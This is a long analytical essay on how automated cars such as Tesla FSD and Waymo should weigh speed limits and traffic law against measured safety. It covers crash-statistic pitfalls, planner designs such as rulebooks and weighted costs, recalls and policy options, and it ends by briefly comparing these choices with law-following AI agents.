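Road type can produce an apparent benefit from nothing. Suppose everyone has 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on city streets, whether or not they use FSD. Tesla's dashboard puts about 65% of FSD miles on highways. If other drivers do 35% of their driving there, the two averages are

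- with FSD: 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.03 crashes per million miles
- other drivers: 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 2 = 1.48 crashes per million miles.

FSD then appears to prevent about 30% of crashes while preventing none.

The cars also differ in age. Teslas on American roads are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all vehicles, and newer cars are more likely to have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. The Swiss Re study added a second benchmark of recent models to account for this, which reduced Waymo's advantage in property damage claims from 88% to 86%. Tesla could add a similar benchmark, and insurance records would be another check. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, cites IIHS figures in which Tesla's insurance losses are "nothing special".

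### A better comparison, and what it leaves out

Tesla's dashboard avoids several of these errors. It compares FSD with manually driven Teslas, separately for each type of road, and uses data from nearly 2 billion miles of FSD driving in 2025. The reduction in major collisions is 40% on local streets and 69% on arterials. Against Teslas without active safety features, the reductions are 71% and 90%, so the choice of comparison car alone changes FSD's relative crash rate by a factor of two or three.

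Even the better comparison has a selection problem, which Tesla acknowledges. The data don't account for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the driving was, and Tesla describes the results as associations rather than proof of cause. Drivers decide when to use FSD. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the most dangerous miles are counted as human driving. A person also always supervises FSD, so the figures measure the driver and software together.

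There is much less evidence from Europe. Tesla's engineering cars drove 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collisions that Tesla attributed to FSD. By the rule of three, the true rate of such collisions could be as high as 3.8 per million miles, about the rate of injury crashes for human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates. Trained engineers were also watching the road throughout.

The dashboard includes a request for an exemption that would let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic. The supporting evidence is a sample of 708 occasions in Europe when FSD was already over the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median of the cars around it. This shows that FSD kept pace with traffic, but it doesn't show whether doing so was safe.

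RDW says it doesn't rely on marketing claims, and Sweden's transport agency says it looks "beyond headline figures". Outsiders can't judge how good RDW's evidence is. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW won't release its test results or explain how it measured safety, citing trade secrets. Norway's road authority has seen some of the Dutch data and told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than those data do. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has worked on European rules for automated driving, saw no reason to keep the results secret.

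Secrecy is a bigger problem for a safety target than for a speed limit, because outsiders can measure a car's speed. If a company says that 50 mph is safe for its cars, outsiders can't check the claim without knowing the number of crashes, the miles driven at each speed, and how the company defines both.

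## How can a machine follow rules and still depart from them when it must?

A car that normally obeys every traffic rule will sometimes be safer if it breaks one. Suppose a truck has stalled ahead of an automated car, and the line to the left of the car's lane is solid. If the car obeys the rules and brakes in its lane, it has a 2% chance of a collision. Crossing the line would break a rule but reduce that chance to 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and a real car would have only rough estimates of the risks.

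Whether the car crosses depends on how its planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, treats rules. Engineers can choose from four main designs.

### Hard caps

With a hard cap, the planner rejects any plan that breaks the rule. If the solid line is a hard rule, the car brakes despite the 2% risk. A hard cap on speed is just as simple, and it is easy to check that the software obeys it.

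Sometimes no available plan keeps the rule. Suppose a car doing 45 mph first reads a 30 mph sign from 10 metres away. It would have to brake at about 11 m/s² to slow to 30 mph by the sign, but its tyres can manage only about 7 m/s² on a dry road. A planner with only a hard cap would reject every plan, so it also needs a way to compare plans that all break the rule.

### Weighted costs

A weighted cost adds everything the developer cares about into one number. For the stalled truck, it could be

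cost = W × (probability of a collision) + (number of rules broken)

where W is how many broken rules a collision is worth. Braking costs 0.02·W, and crossing costs 0.001·W + 1. Crossing is cheaper when 0.019·W is more than 1, so the car crosses if W is above about 53. Most people would surely rate a collision as worse than 53 line crossings, so a sensible weight makes the car cross.

But if the car crosses and hits oncoming traffic, that could be much worse than running into the truck at low speed. If it would be ten times as harmful, crossing is better only when W is above 100. If it would be more than 20 times as harmful, braking is better whatever the value of W.

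The shape of a speeding penalty matters as well as its size. On the example road, where the limit is 45 mph, each extra 1 mph saves a little under 1.8 seconds per mile. If the planner minimises travel time plus a penalty of 2 seconds for each mph over the limit, the car holds 45 mph. If the penalty is instead the square of the excess, in seconds, the first fraction of a mile per hour adds almost no penalty, and the car settles at 45.9 mph. Giving the squared penalty a larger weight brings the speed closer to 45 mph but never fully down to it.

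*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses squared penalties for breaking rules. Most of the team works at Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's self-driving truck company. The planner sorts its rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and gives each tier a much larger weight than the one below. Only physical bounds on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints, while the speed limit and collision avoidance are soft.

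The team chose squared penalties because they made the calculation more reliable, and accepted that very small violations would carry almost no penalty. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner's compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 percentage points lower than that of the recorded human drivers. Most of that difference came from difficult scenes where the planner took a very different path from the human driver. The planner makes a new plan ten times a second and records how far it departs from each rule, so an engineer can later see which rule it relaxed and by how much.

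### Rulebooks

A rulebook ranks the rules instead of weighting them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at the self-driving company nuTonomy and presented it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives every possible plan a score, which is zero if the plan complies and higher the more it violates the rule. If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two plans on the top rule first, and a lower rule matters only when the plans tie on every rule above it.

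If avoiding collisions ranks above staying inside solid lines, the car crosses the line to pass the truck. If the order is reversed, it brakes and would still brake if the risk of a collision were 90% instead of 2%.

| Design | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Solid line as a hard rule | Brakes |
| Weighted cost, W = 10 | Brakes (cost 0.2 against 1.01) |
| Weighted cost, W = 100 | Crosses (cost 1.1 against 2) |
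| Rulebook, safety first | Crosses |
| Rulebook, law first | Brakes |

A rulebook needs no hard caps, because it can compare two plans even if both are terrible. That makes careful scoring of violations important. Censi and colleagues discuss three scores for a limit of 45 km/h. The first is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, so a car that is already speeding can't improve its score by slowing down. The second is the number of seconds above the limit, and the third multiplies those seconds by the largest excess.

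The last two can rank plans differently. Suppose one plan exceeds the limit for four seconds and peaks at 50 km/h, while another exceeds it for three seconds and peaks at 60 km/h. The second plan is better if only the time counts (3 against 4), but much worse if the size of the excess counts too (45 against 20).

The order of the rules can also have bad results. In one simulated test, a car doing 21 mph could not avoid hitting one of two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked as worse, the planner kept the car in its lane, so it hit the vehicle there at a higher speed, because the developer had ranked avoiding blame above reducing harm.

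Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices alone, and that regulation should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked, so a regulator could fix the most important priorities and let each company decide the rest. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and the team estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

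Later work ranks the speed limit in different places. An example in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) ranks it level with lane keeping, below clearance from parked vehicles and above comfort. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks staying inside the solid line second only to avoiding collisions. Its planner still crossed the line in one test to overtake a car from the shoulder. In another test it stopped, because stopping broke only lower-ranked rules about speed.

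### When a trivial difference decides

A strict ranking is seriously flawed because any difference on the top rule, however small, overrides everything below it. If braking behind the truck carried a 0.1001% risk of collision and crossing the line carried a 0.1% risk, a safety-first planner would cross, even though this would prevent only one collision in a million such encounters.

The flaw is worse for speed. A planner that ranks safety above arriving would keep the car in the depot, because a car that never travels has no crashes.

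The usual remedy is a threshold below which the top rule counts as fully satisfied. Censi and colleagues use one for the gap between the car and a parked vehicle. The score is max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the gap and C₀ is a distance that the developer considers sufficient, so any gap wider than C₀ scores zero. The same can be done for collision risk:

score = max(0, p − p₀)

where p is the risk and p₀ is the highest risk that the developer is willing to ignore. With p₀ at 0.5%, braking behind the truck scores 1.5% in the original example and crossing scores zero, so the car crosses. When the risks are 0.1001% and 0.1%, both score zero, and the rule about the solid line decides.

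Ignoring small differences between plans instead can make the planner's ranking circular, though it may seem more natural. Suppose the planner compares three plans and ignores any difference in risk smaller than 0.5 percentage points.

| Plan | Collision risk | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2 |
| B | 0.4% | 1 |
| C | 0.8% | 0 |

B beats A, because their risks count as equal and B breaks fewer rules. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because the 0.8-point difference in risk is too large to ignore. A fixed threshold avoids this cycle by giving each plan a single score that doesn't depend on the alternatives.

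A fixed threshold still creates an arbitrary cutoff. If it is set at 0.5%, the car treats a 0.49% risk the same as a 0.01% risk but differently from a 0.51% risk. A weighted cost avoids this. If the weight on risk, W, is 1,000, the car breaks one rule only if doing so reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, whatever the initial risk.

No finite set of weights can reproduce a strict ranking in general, because some differences in risk will always be too small, even when weighted, to outweigh the lower rules. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by changing the weights while the planner works. The method starts with all the rules in one weighted sum, then repeatedly shrinks the weights of the lower rules relative to the higher ones. The lower rules help guide the search early on, but the ranking determines the result by the end. This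 makes a ranking easier to compute, but a trivial difference on a higher rule can still override a large difference on a lower one, so the rules would still need thresholds.

### Writing a traffic rule in logic

Whichever design a developer chooses, the software needs an exact test of whether a plan breaks a rule. Researchers often write these tests in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The operator G means "at every moment", and F means "at some moment in the future". A speed limit is then

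G(speed ≤ limit)

and a ban on crossing solid lines is

G(¬cross_solid_line)

where ¬ means "not". A rule can also have a time window. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, write part of a Chinese rule on yellow lights as F[0,3](speed < 0.5), which requires the car to slow to under 0.5 km/h at some point in the next three time steps.

Some versions of temporal logic produce a score instead of a yes or no. *μDrive* (2024), a system that lets users write driving rules for a car, describes this score as the distance from a violation. For the speed rule, it is the smallest value of the limit minus the speed. A car that peaks at 42 mph in a 45 mph zone scores 3, and one that peaks at 47 scores −2.

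Speed limits are easy to turn into rules for a computer because they are already numbers, but other traffic laws use words that a computer can't test. In *No driver, No Regulation?*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reviewed the Chinese road traffic regulations and found 25 articles on how to drive, 11 of which restrict speed. Some articles forbid drivers to "hinder" others but don't define the word.

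*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), reports that Yu and colleagues propose using recordings of human traffic to choose thresholds for vague rules. This is reasonable if drivers mostly behave well, but engineers made the same assumption when they based speed limits on the 85th percentile of measured speeds. If most drivers follow other cars too closely, the software will learn to treat that distance as legal.

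### Base rules with coded exceptions

The fourth design writes the permitted departures into the rule itself. The survey gives the example of a solid line that a car may cross to get past a stalled vehicle, if it does so with caution. A simple version in temporal logic is

G(cross_solid_line ⇒ (stalled_vehicle_ahead ∧ oncoming_lane_clear))

where ⇒ means "only if" here and ∧ means "and". The car in the example may pass the truck if the oncoming lane is clear. It doesn't have to compare 2% with 0.1%, because whoever wrote the exception has already decided that crossing is acceptable in this kind of situation. If the car later has to justify the manoeuvre, it can point to the exception it used.

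An exception works only if somebody thought of the situation in advance and described it correctly, which is harder than it looks. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, wrote one for the German rule on red lights. The base rule requires a car to stop behind the line. The exception allows it to cross if an emergency vehicle is behind it. In simplified form, the result is

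G(red_light ⇒ (stopped_behind_line ∨ (emergency_vehicle_behind ∧ cross_line)))

where ∨ means "or". This permits the car to make way but doesn't require it to. A car that stays put and blocks an ambulance also satisfies the formula, although Manas and Paschke treat that case as a violation. To catch it, the software would need a second rule that makes crossing a duty.

They used the formulas to check recorded or hand-edited trajectories rather than to drive a car, and assumed the software had correctly detected the emergency vehicle. Checking one rule took about 2.7 seconds on average. A car at 45 mph travels 54 metres in that time, so they suggest running the check only when something unusual is present, such as an emergency vehicle.

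An exception can also be so broad that it replaces the rule. The survey describes a system by McLachlan and colleagues that allows a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match police practice. On the example road, this lets a car drive at a little over 47 mph. Because the tolerance always applies, it effectively raises the speed limit for the car.

### Planners that learn from people

Many newer planners learn to drive by imitating recordings of human drivers, so they learn to speed even if nobody writes a rule that allows it. Suppose a developer trains a planner on traffic from the example road. If the training minimises the squared difference between the planner's speed and the human's, and nothing in the data separates fast drivers from slow ones, the planner minimises its error by driving at the mean speed, 48 mph. If the training instead teaches it to reproduce the full range of human behaviour,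 it exceeds the limit 69% of the time, as people there do.

*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) found speeding in more than 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, a widely used collection of recorded driving. A developer could delete those scenes, but on a road like the one in the example, this would remove most of the drivers, along with all the useful data on how they handled lanes, junctions and pedestrians.

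Tang and colleagues instead train the planner in two stages. It first learns to predict how people drive. It then generates several possible plans for each scene, and a reward based on written rules makes the better ones more likely. The reward is

R = (safety checks) × (weighted sum of comfort, speed limit compliance and progress)

Each safety check is 1 if the plan passes and 0 if it fails. A plan that hits something or leaves the drivable area scores zero, however comfortable it is. The speed limit is only one term in the weighted sum, so the planner can trade some compliance for progress if the weights allow it.

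This arrangement nearly failed under the standard training method, which compares the plans within each scene and rescales their rewards so that every scene has the same spread. If two safe plans have rewards of 0.90 and 0.92 because one is slightly smoother, their rescaled rewards are −1 and +1. If one plan crashes and gets 0 while the other gets 0.92, their rescaled rewards are also −1 and +1, so the planner learns as much from a slightly rough ride as from a crash. Nearly 80% of the groups of plans contained no safety violation, so comfort dominated the training. Tang and colleagues fixed this by dividing by the same constant in every scene, which makes the crash in this example count 46 times as much as the rough ride.

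*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to parts of the British Highway Code. Its speed rule takes the lowest of four maximum speeds, set for the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility, which gives the planner a specific number for the basic speed rule. The reward rises when an action satisfies the rules and falls when it differs from what an expert driver did. With this training, the planner passed 97.6% of rule checks, up from 92.9%.

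That cuts the failures by about two thirds, but the test used recorded moments from a simulator, so the car's decisions never affected what happened next. The same rule checker both supplied the training reward and graded the results. If it misjudges icy roads, for example, the planner can learn the mistake and still get a good grade.

A planner also has to keep applying a speed limit after the sign is out of view. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test of whether planners obey traffic signs, includes a retrained planner that stores the last relevant sign and its number, so that it applies the restriction throughout the zone. Tesla's FSD may have lacked a similar record in the Belgian test, where the correct limit sometimes disappeared from the screen.

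Scoring a planner on how closely it resembles human drivers can hide progress on safety and legal compliance. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared their planner with recorded human drivers on 16 safety and regulatory rules and found that the two differed by an average of only 0.04 percentage points. On two rules that measured closeness to the human's route, the planner did 10.1 points worse. A benchmark that combines both kinds of rule would lower a planner's score for leaving the human's path, even if the new path was just as safe and legal.

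### Adding a compliance layer

A developer can add a separate layer that checks each plan and corrects it before the car acts, instead of retraining the planner. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. Its layer predicts whether the planned movement will break a rule on speed, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. If it will, the layer replaces the plan's target with a legal one, such as a lower speed, and adds a constraint to keep the car from breaking the rule again. When a plan breaks several rules, a priority list determines which one the layer corrects first.

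On recorded Chinese highway traffic, the layer raised overall compliance from 13.85% to 84.46%. The first figure may be so low partly because the rules are strict. At more than 100 km/h, a car must stay at least 100 metres behind the next one, and much ordinary traffic would break that rule. The result shows that a separate layer can correct a planner that takes little account of the law, but it is a poor guide to how often today's vehicles break rules.

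A compliance layer corrects speeding that the planner learned from people. If the planner sets a target of 48 mph where the limit is 45, the layer lowers it to 45, whatever the reason for the higher target. The layer needs the right limit, though, and somebody has to write and update all of its rules.

Language models could do some of that work. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that uses language models to work out which Chinese traffic laws apply in a scene and what those laws require. On 5,897 scenes, the method improved the matching of laws to scenes by 29.1%. The researchers also built a compliance layer and tested an onboard monitor in the field. In their survey, Manas and colleagues warn that language models can invent rules or misread exceptions. They suggest a more cautious approach in which lawyers write rules in restricted English that a program can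 translate exactly.

### Searching for violations

A car can drive for a long time before it meets a situation in which its software breaks a rule, so it makes sense to search for such situations in a simulator. LawBreaker does this for traffic laws written in temporal logic. It runs the driving software in a scene, checks the recorded trip against the laws, and uses the result to create new scenes more likely to cause a violation. It tries to find as many different kinds of violation as it can.

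Sun and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, on 24 Chinese traffic laws. Apollo broke 14 of them, and 173 of the generated scenes ended in accidents. In one scene, the light turned yellow when the car was at the stop line. The law allowed it to continue, but it delayed so long that it crossed on red. In another, it sped through a yellow light although it had room to stop, and caused a crash.

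The test uses deliberately difficult scenes, so these numbers don't indicate how often Apollo would break the law on real roads, but they give its developers specific faults to repair. A test that only counted collisions could easily miss the first fault, because a car can run a red light many times without hitting anything.

### Two recalls

Waymo's recall of June 2026 shows what can go wrong when software ranks dangers badly. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone.

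The filing gives two possible causes, which may have occurred together. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, the car departs from a rule to avoid a hazard, as in the stalled truck example, but here the departure is a mistake. A planner that treats a slow vehicle as a danger and a row of cones as only a road marking will cross the cones, just as it would cross a solid line. But the cones also warn of workers and machinery that the car may not have seen yet.

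Waymo finished updating the cars on June 29. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them higher priority over other hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is sensible because it reduces the harm even when the software is unsure whether the car is in a construction zone. The update didn't solve the whole problem, since the US 101 incident that preceded California's freeway ban happened after it.

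In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars with an early version of FSD that let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The software did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature but disabled it with a software update after meetings with NHTSA.

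Tesla's rolling stop was a base rule with a coded exception. It worked as Tesla designed it, but traffic law contains no such exception. Many human drivers roll through stop signs when nobody is around, and Tesla turned that habit into a setting, as it later did with the speed offset.

An onboard monitor checking the ordinary stop-sign rule would have caught every rolling stop the software made on purpose. It might have missed the construction zones, because a monitor that relies on the car's own sensors and software can't check the rules for a zone the car hasn't recognised.

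## Should the law or measured safety come first?

Engineers know how to build a planner that ranks safety above the law and one that ranks the law above safety, but somebody has to choose the order. On the example road, a developer might sincerely believe that its car is safe at 48 mph, the average speed of traffic, although the limit is 45.

The conflict here is mostly between safety and time, although people often treat it as one between safety and obedience. The evidence so far suggests that the same car is safer at 45 mph than at 48. A developer that cared only about measured harm would hardly ever exceed a limit, and would stay well below it on many streets. Most people who want automated cars to speed want them to be quick as well as safe enough, which is reasonable but needs a justification other than safety.

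### The case for measured safety

Legislatures set speed limits largely to prevent harm, so keeping to a limit seems odd when it prevents none. Brad Templeton, in *Going the Speed Limit*, an essay on self-driving cars, points out that a safe driver doesn't become reckless by going from 65 mph to 66. Risk rises gradually, and the acceptable speed depends on the driver, the car, the road and the weather. Templeton thinks the rules for moving vehicles express two principles, to be safe and not to impede traffic unfairly, and that the detailed rules exist because human drivers apply those principles badly. Software that applied them well could roll through a stop sign when its sensors detect nobody nearby, or turn on red at an hour when the reason for the ban doesn't apply.

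An instruction to "be safe" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable to save a minute. Someone driving to work and someone crossing the street with a pram will disagree about that, and better crash data won't make them agree. A speed limit settles the disagreement with a number. It may be a poor number, but an elected legislature has a better claim to choose it than a car company does.

Some limits are poor. As the second section showed, competent methods can give limits anywhere from 25 to 40 mph for the same urban road. But a car can legally drive slower than a limit that is too high, and a limit that is too low delays its passengers, by five seconds per mile compared with average traffic on the example road. So obeying a bad limit rarely forces a car to do anything dangerous, except possibly on a freeway where everyone else is much faster.

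The Road to Autonomy's *Waymo's Highway Launch*, a newsletter article from November 2025, focuses on that exception. It calls a car doing 65 mph in much faster traffic "a rolling obstacle" that forces other drivers to overtake, change lanes and brake. It suggests that Waymo may have chosen a speed that is easy to defend to regulators over a safer one. The publisher sells market intelligence and advice to investors and companies, and faster robotaxis could carry more passengers a day. Tesla made a similar argument to European regulators, and the cars it sells are more attractive if they keep up with traffic.

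This argument is weak because it relies on Solomon's curve, which greatly exaggerates the danger to slow vehicles, not because there is a commercial interest behind it. A narrower concern remains, because a car 10 mph slower than freeway traffic is involved in more than twice as many overtakings, and nobody knows exactly how many crashes that adds.

### Would people take the wheel?

Templeton also argues that holding cars strictly to the speed limit could make roads more dangerous even if slow cars are not a hazard themselves, because owners would switch the software off. A car that keeps to 65 mph on a freeway where others do 75 has to stay in the right-hand lane, where it keeps braking for merging traffic. Its owner gets impatient, takes over and drives at 75. The argument assumes that people crash more often than the software does.

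The essay works this out with numbers that Templeton describes as arbitrary guesses. Over 360 million miles, they are

- software at 65 mph: 1 death
- software at 75 mph: 1.2 deaths
- people at 75 mph: 2 deaths.

If a share x of owners switch to driving themselves, the strict policy leads to (1 − x)·1 + x·2 = 1 + x deaths, which equals 1.2 when x is 20%. Letting the software speed therefore saves lives if more than a fifth of owners would switch.

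More generally, if a is the number of deaths with software at the limit, b the number with software at the speed of traffic and h the number with human drivers, the break-even share is

x = (b − a) / (h − a)

Two of Templeton's guesses matter a lot. The first is that risk is only 20% higher at 75 mph than at 65, but in the Australian rural studies it would be about three times as high. The second is that software at 75 mph has 60% of the human death rate. Based on Waymo's injury record, 20% may be closer, at least on city streets. The table gives the break-even share for each combination.

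| Deaths with software at 75 mph | Risk 20% higher at 75 than at 65 | Risk three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (Templeton's guess) | 20% | 50% |
| 0.4 (a fifth of the human rate) | 4% | 14% |

A steeper rise in risk favours the strict policy, while safer software favours letting the car speed, because each owner who takes the wheel then gives up more protection. The answer ranges from 4% to 50%, so the argument depends on how many owners would switch, and Templeton gives no evidence about that.

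Templeton's calculation also includes time, assuming that people can use 70% of their time in a self-driving car productively. Holding the cars to 65 mph wastes an extra 36 years of waking time over the 360 million miles but prevents 0.2 deaths, which Templeton equates to about 8 years. On those figures, speeding saves far more years than it loses. If the risk at 75 mph is three times as high, though, the slower speed prevents 0.8 deaths, equivalent to about 32 years, and the advantage almost disappears. The comparison also assumes that it doesn't matter who loses the years, although the passengers save the time and some of those killed would be other people.

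The argument applies best to a privately owned car with a steering wheel. A robotaxi passenger can't take over, but could drive their own car next time. Doing so would save less than three minutes of freeway time on the 21-mile trip across Phoenix described earlier, so few customers seem likely to leave over speed alone. *The numbers say let Robocars exceed the speed limit*, Templeton's 2013 blog post introducing the essay, is also about cars that speed at a human's request, as early prototypes did. In a robotaxi, the company would decide whether to speed.

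Templeton prefers the French system to letting software speed. French motorways have a limit of 130 km/h (81 mph), the police reportedly ticket any excess, and almost nobody goes faster. Under that system, an automated car could obey the limit and keep up with traffic, and its owner would gain nothing by taking the wheel. The argument for letting software speed is therefore about what to do while enforcement remains lax.

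### The case for the law

A company that lets its cars exceed the speed limit whenever it thinks this is safe is judging its own exceptions to the law, and it has an incentive to judge them leniently. Tesla's misleading safety statistics are a reason to take this risk seriously.

The basic speed rule already trusts the operator's judgement, but only to lower the speed. If a company underestimates the danger on the example road, its car still goes no faster than 45 mph. Letting the company also use its judgement to exceed the limit would remove that cap on its worst mistakes.

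Much of the risk also falls on people who haven't agreed to it. When a robotaxi drives at 48 mph instead of 45, its passengers save a few seconds, while a pedestrian who steps out in front of it is more likely to be hit. Admittedly, the pedestrian didn't agree to cars at 45 mph either, and may be far safer near a robotaxi at 48 than near a human driver at the same speed. That is a good reason to allow robotaxis, but it doesn't justify letting them speed, because the pedestrian would be safer still if the same robotaxi drove at 45.

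Predictability is a stronger argument for obeying some laws than others. Other people rely on cars to behave as they expect, and on the example road they expect about 48 mph. Templeton describes how Google's early cars waited at four-way stops while other drivers kept going ahead of them out of turn, until engineers programmed the cars to be a little more assertive. Being predictable can therefore mean following local custom. The argument is much stronger for rules that people treat as guarantees. A pedestrian crossing on a walk signal relies on every car to stop, and a construction worker behind a row of cones relies on drivers to stay out.

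A software error also repeats across a fleet. If a company wrongly concludes that 48 mph is as safe as 45, all of its cars act on that mistake every day. Templeton sees an advantage in this, because one correction fixes every car, whereas drivers learn very little from another driver's mistake. But somebody has to find the error first. When a car drives into a construction zone, the fault is obvious immediately, but a slightly excessive speed can be detected only in crash rates, and only after hundreds of millions of miles.

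Finally, a public body can change a limit openly. Wales published the casualty figures for its 20 mph limit, and a political party is now campaigning to scrap the limit. Voters can't campaign against a speed offset if they don't know it exists. Public bodies are slow, though, and some follow bad methods, such as Florida's rule on 85th-percentile speeds. An open process doesn't prevent such mistakes, but it makes them easier to find and contest.

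### Middle positions

Several policies give some weight to both the law and measured risk. They are easiest to compare in three particular places. The first is the example road on a clear day, and the second is the freeway from the third section, where the limit is 60 mph and traffic averages 70. The third is a street beside a school, where the limit is 25 mph and traffic averages 30. Parked cars hide the pavement there, and a child could step out 8 metres ahead. According to the stopping formula, a car travelling at 17 mph with a half-second reaction time can stop within 8 metres on a dry road.

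The table gives speeds in mph, assuming that the software recognises the danger beside the school and that the basic speed rule still applies under every policy except the first two.

| Policy | Example road | Freeway | Beside the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with traffic | 48 | 70 | 30 |
| Posted limit alone | 45 | 60 | 25 |
| Lower of the limit and the speed safe for conditions | 45 | 60 | 17 |
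| The same, but faster to avoid imminent harm | 45 | 60, rarely more | 17 |
| The same, with a regulator's 10% tolerance | 48 | 66 | 17 |
| The same, with reports of bad limits | 45 until the limit changes | 60 until the limit changes | 17 |

#### The lower of two speeds

If a vehicle must drive at the lower of the legal limit and the safe speed, measured risk plays a large role, but it can only reduce the vehicle's speed below the limit, never raise it above. Beside the school, measured risk matters far more than the posted limit.

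This policy still leaves the freeway car 10 mph slower than the traffic around it. It also depends on a sensible estimate of the safe speed. A developer afraid of any crash could make its cars drive very slowly everywhere. A regulator would have to watch for that too, since a very slow car can disrupt traffic without reducing its own risk much.

#### Exceptions for imminent harm

An exception for imminent harm would hardly ever apply on the example road, and almost never beside the school, where braking is nearly always the better response. On the freeway, it would cover rare emergencies, such as a truck drifting into the car's lane.

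Such an exception, like Waymo's for freeways, could gradually come to cover routine overtaking. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026), an opinion piece, offers a useful remedy for exceptions in general. Manufacturers would have to identify in advance the situations in which ordinary rules may conflict with safety or with an official's directions, then demonstrate what the vehicle does in each. Tsipursky discusses ambulances, police hand signals and construction workers rather than speeding. Crash averages don't capture a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, and in July 2026 NHTSA warned that driverless vehicles were repeatedly interfering with first responders. The agency is now working on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, and Tsipursky wants them to include tests of how vehicles handle these situations.

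The same method would work for speed. The standard could, for instance, let a car exceed the limit by up to 8 mph for no more than five seconds, and require it to record the hazard each time. If a fleet used the exception on every trip, regulators would know from the records that the exception had become an ordinary speed offset.

#### A tolerance set by regulators

If a regulator sets the tolerance, the company no longer judges its own exceptions to the speed limit. With a 10% tolerance, the car keeps pace with average traffic on the example road, but the Australian studies suggest a much higher risk of a casualty crash. Saving five seconds per mile does not seem worth that risk.

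With the tolerance, the car drives at 66 mph on the freeway instead of 60. By Hauer's formula, this roughly halves its overtakings, to about 1.8 per mile. The tolerance then reduces total crashes only if same-direction crashes make up more than about two thirds of the total for a car at 60 mph. This assumes that same-direction crashes fall in proportion to overtakings and that other crashes double with every 10 km/h of added speed, as on the Australian rural roads. Same-direction crashes may make up that share of minor crashes on some busy freeways, so a regulator with good local data could defend a tolerance there. They are less likely to make up that share of fatal crashes.

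Beside the school, the tolerance makes no difference as long as the software recognises the danger. If it doesn't, a car at the 25 mph limit hits the child at about 21 mph, and a car using the tolerance hits the child at about 25 mph. So a regulator should exclude school streets from the tolerance, which has no benefit there.

Templeton suggests a tidier version, based on a special licence that Nevada created for people who operate self-driving cars. A state could attach different speed limits to that licence, valid only while the holder uses a certified car. Templeton concedes that the privilege would have to depend on the car rather than the person. But a separate legal limit for certified vehicles would be more honest than a tolerance, because the state would have to defend the higher limit in public.

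#### Reporting bad limits

A developer can also keep to a limit it considers wrong and send the road agency its evidence. Automated cars measure the traffic around them all day, so they could supply far more data than an engineer with a radar gun.

On the example road, the report would show that most drivers exceed the limit, and the agency could raise the limit or redesign the road to slow them down. On the freeway, the 85th percentile is about 76 mph, so an agency that followed the national manual might post 75, and the automated car could legally keep up with traffic. But Farmer's study found that higher limits were associated with more deaths, so a report that contained only traffic speeds could lead the agency to make the freeway more dangerous. The report should also include hard braking, near misses and crashes.

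Companies would also have little reason to report limits that are too high, because their cars can go slower. But those are the reports that matter beside the school, because human drivers will keep doing 30 there until somebody changes the sign or the street. A regulator could require companies to report limits that look either too high or too low.

### AI agents that do not drive

Developers of AI agents face the same choice. An agent is software that carries out tasks on a computer, such as writing code, buying things or moving money. Its developer can design it to obey the law, to do what people doing the same task usually do, or to avoid causing harm.

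O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue for agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves the user. A henchman is like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police stop, and who can't be distinguished from an honest driver from the roadside.

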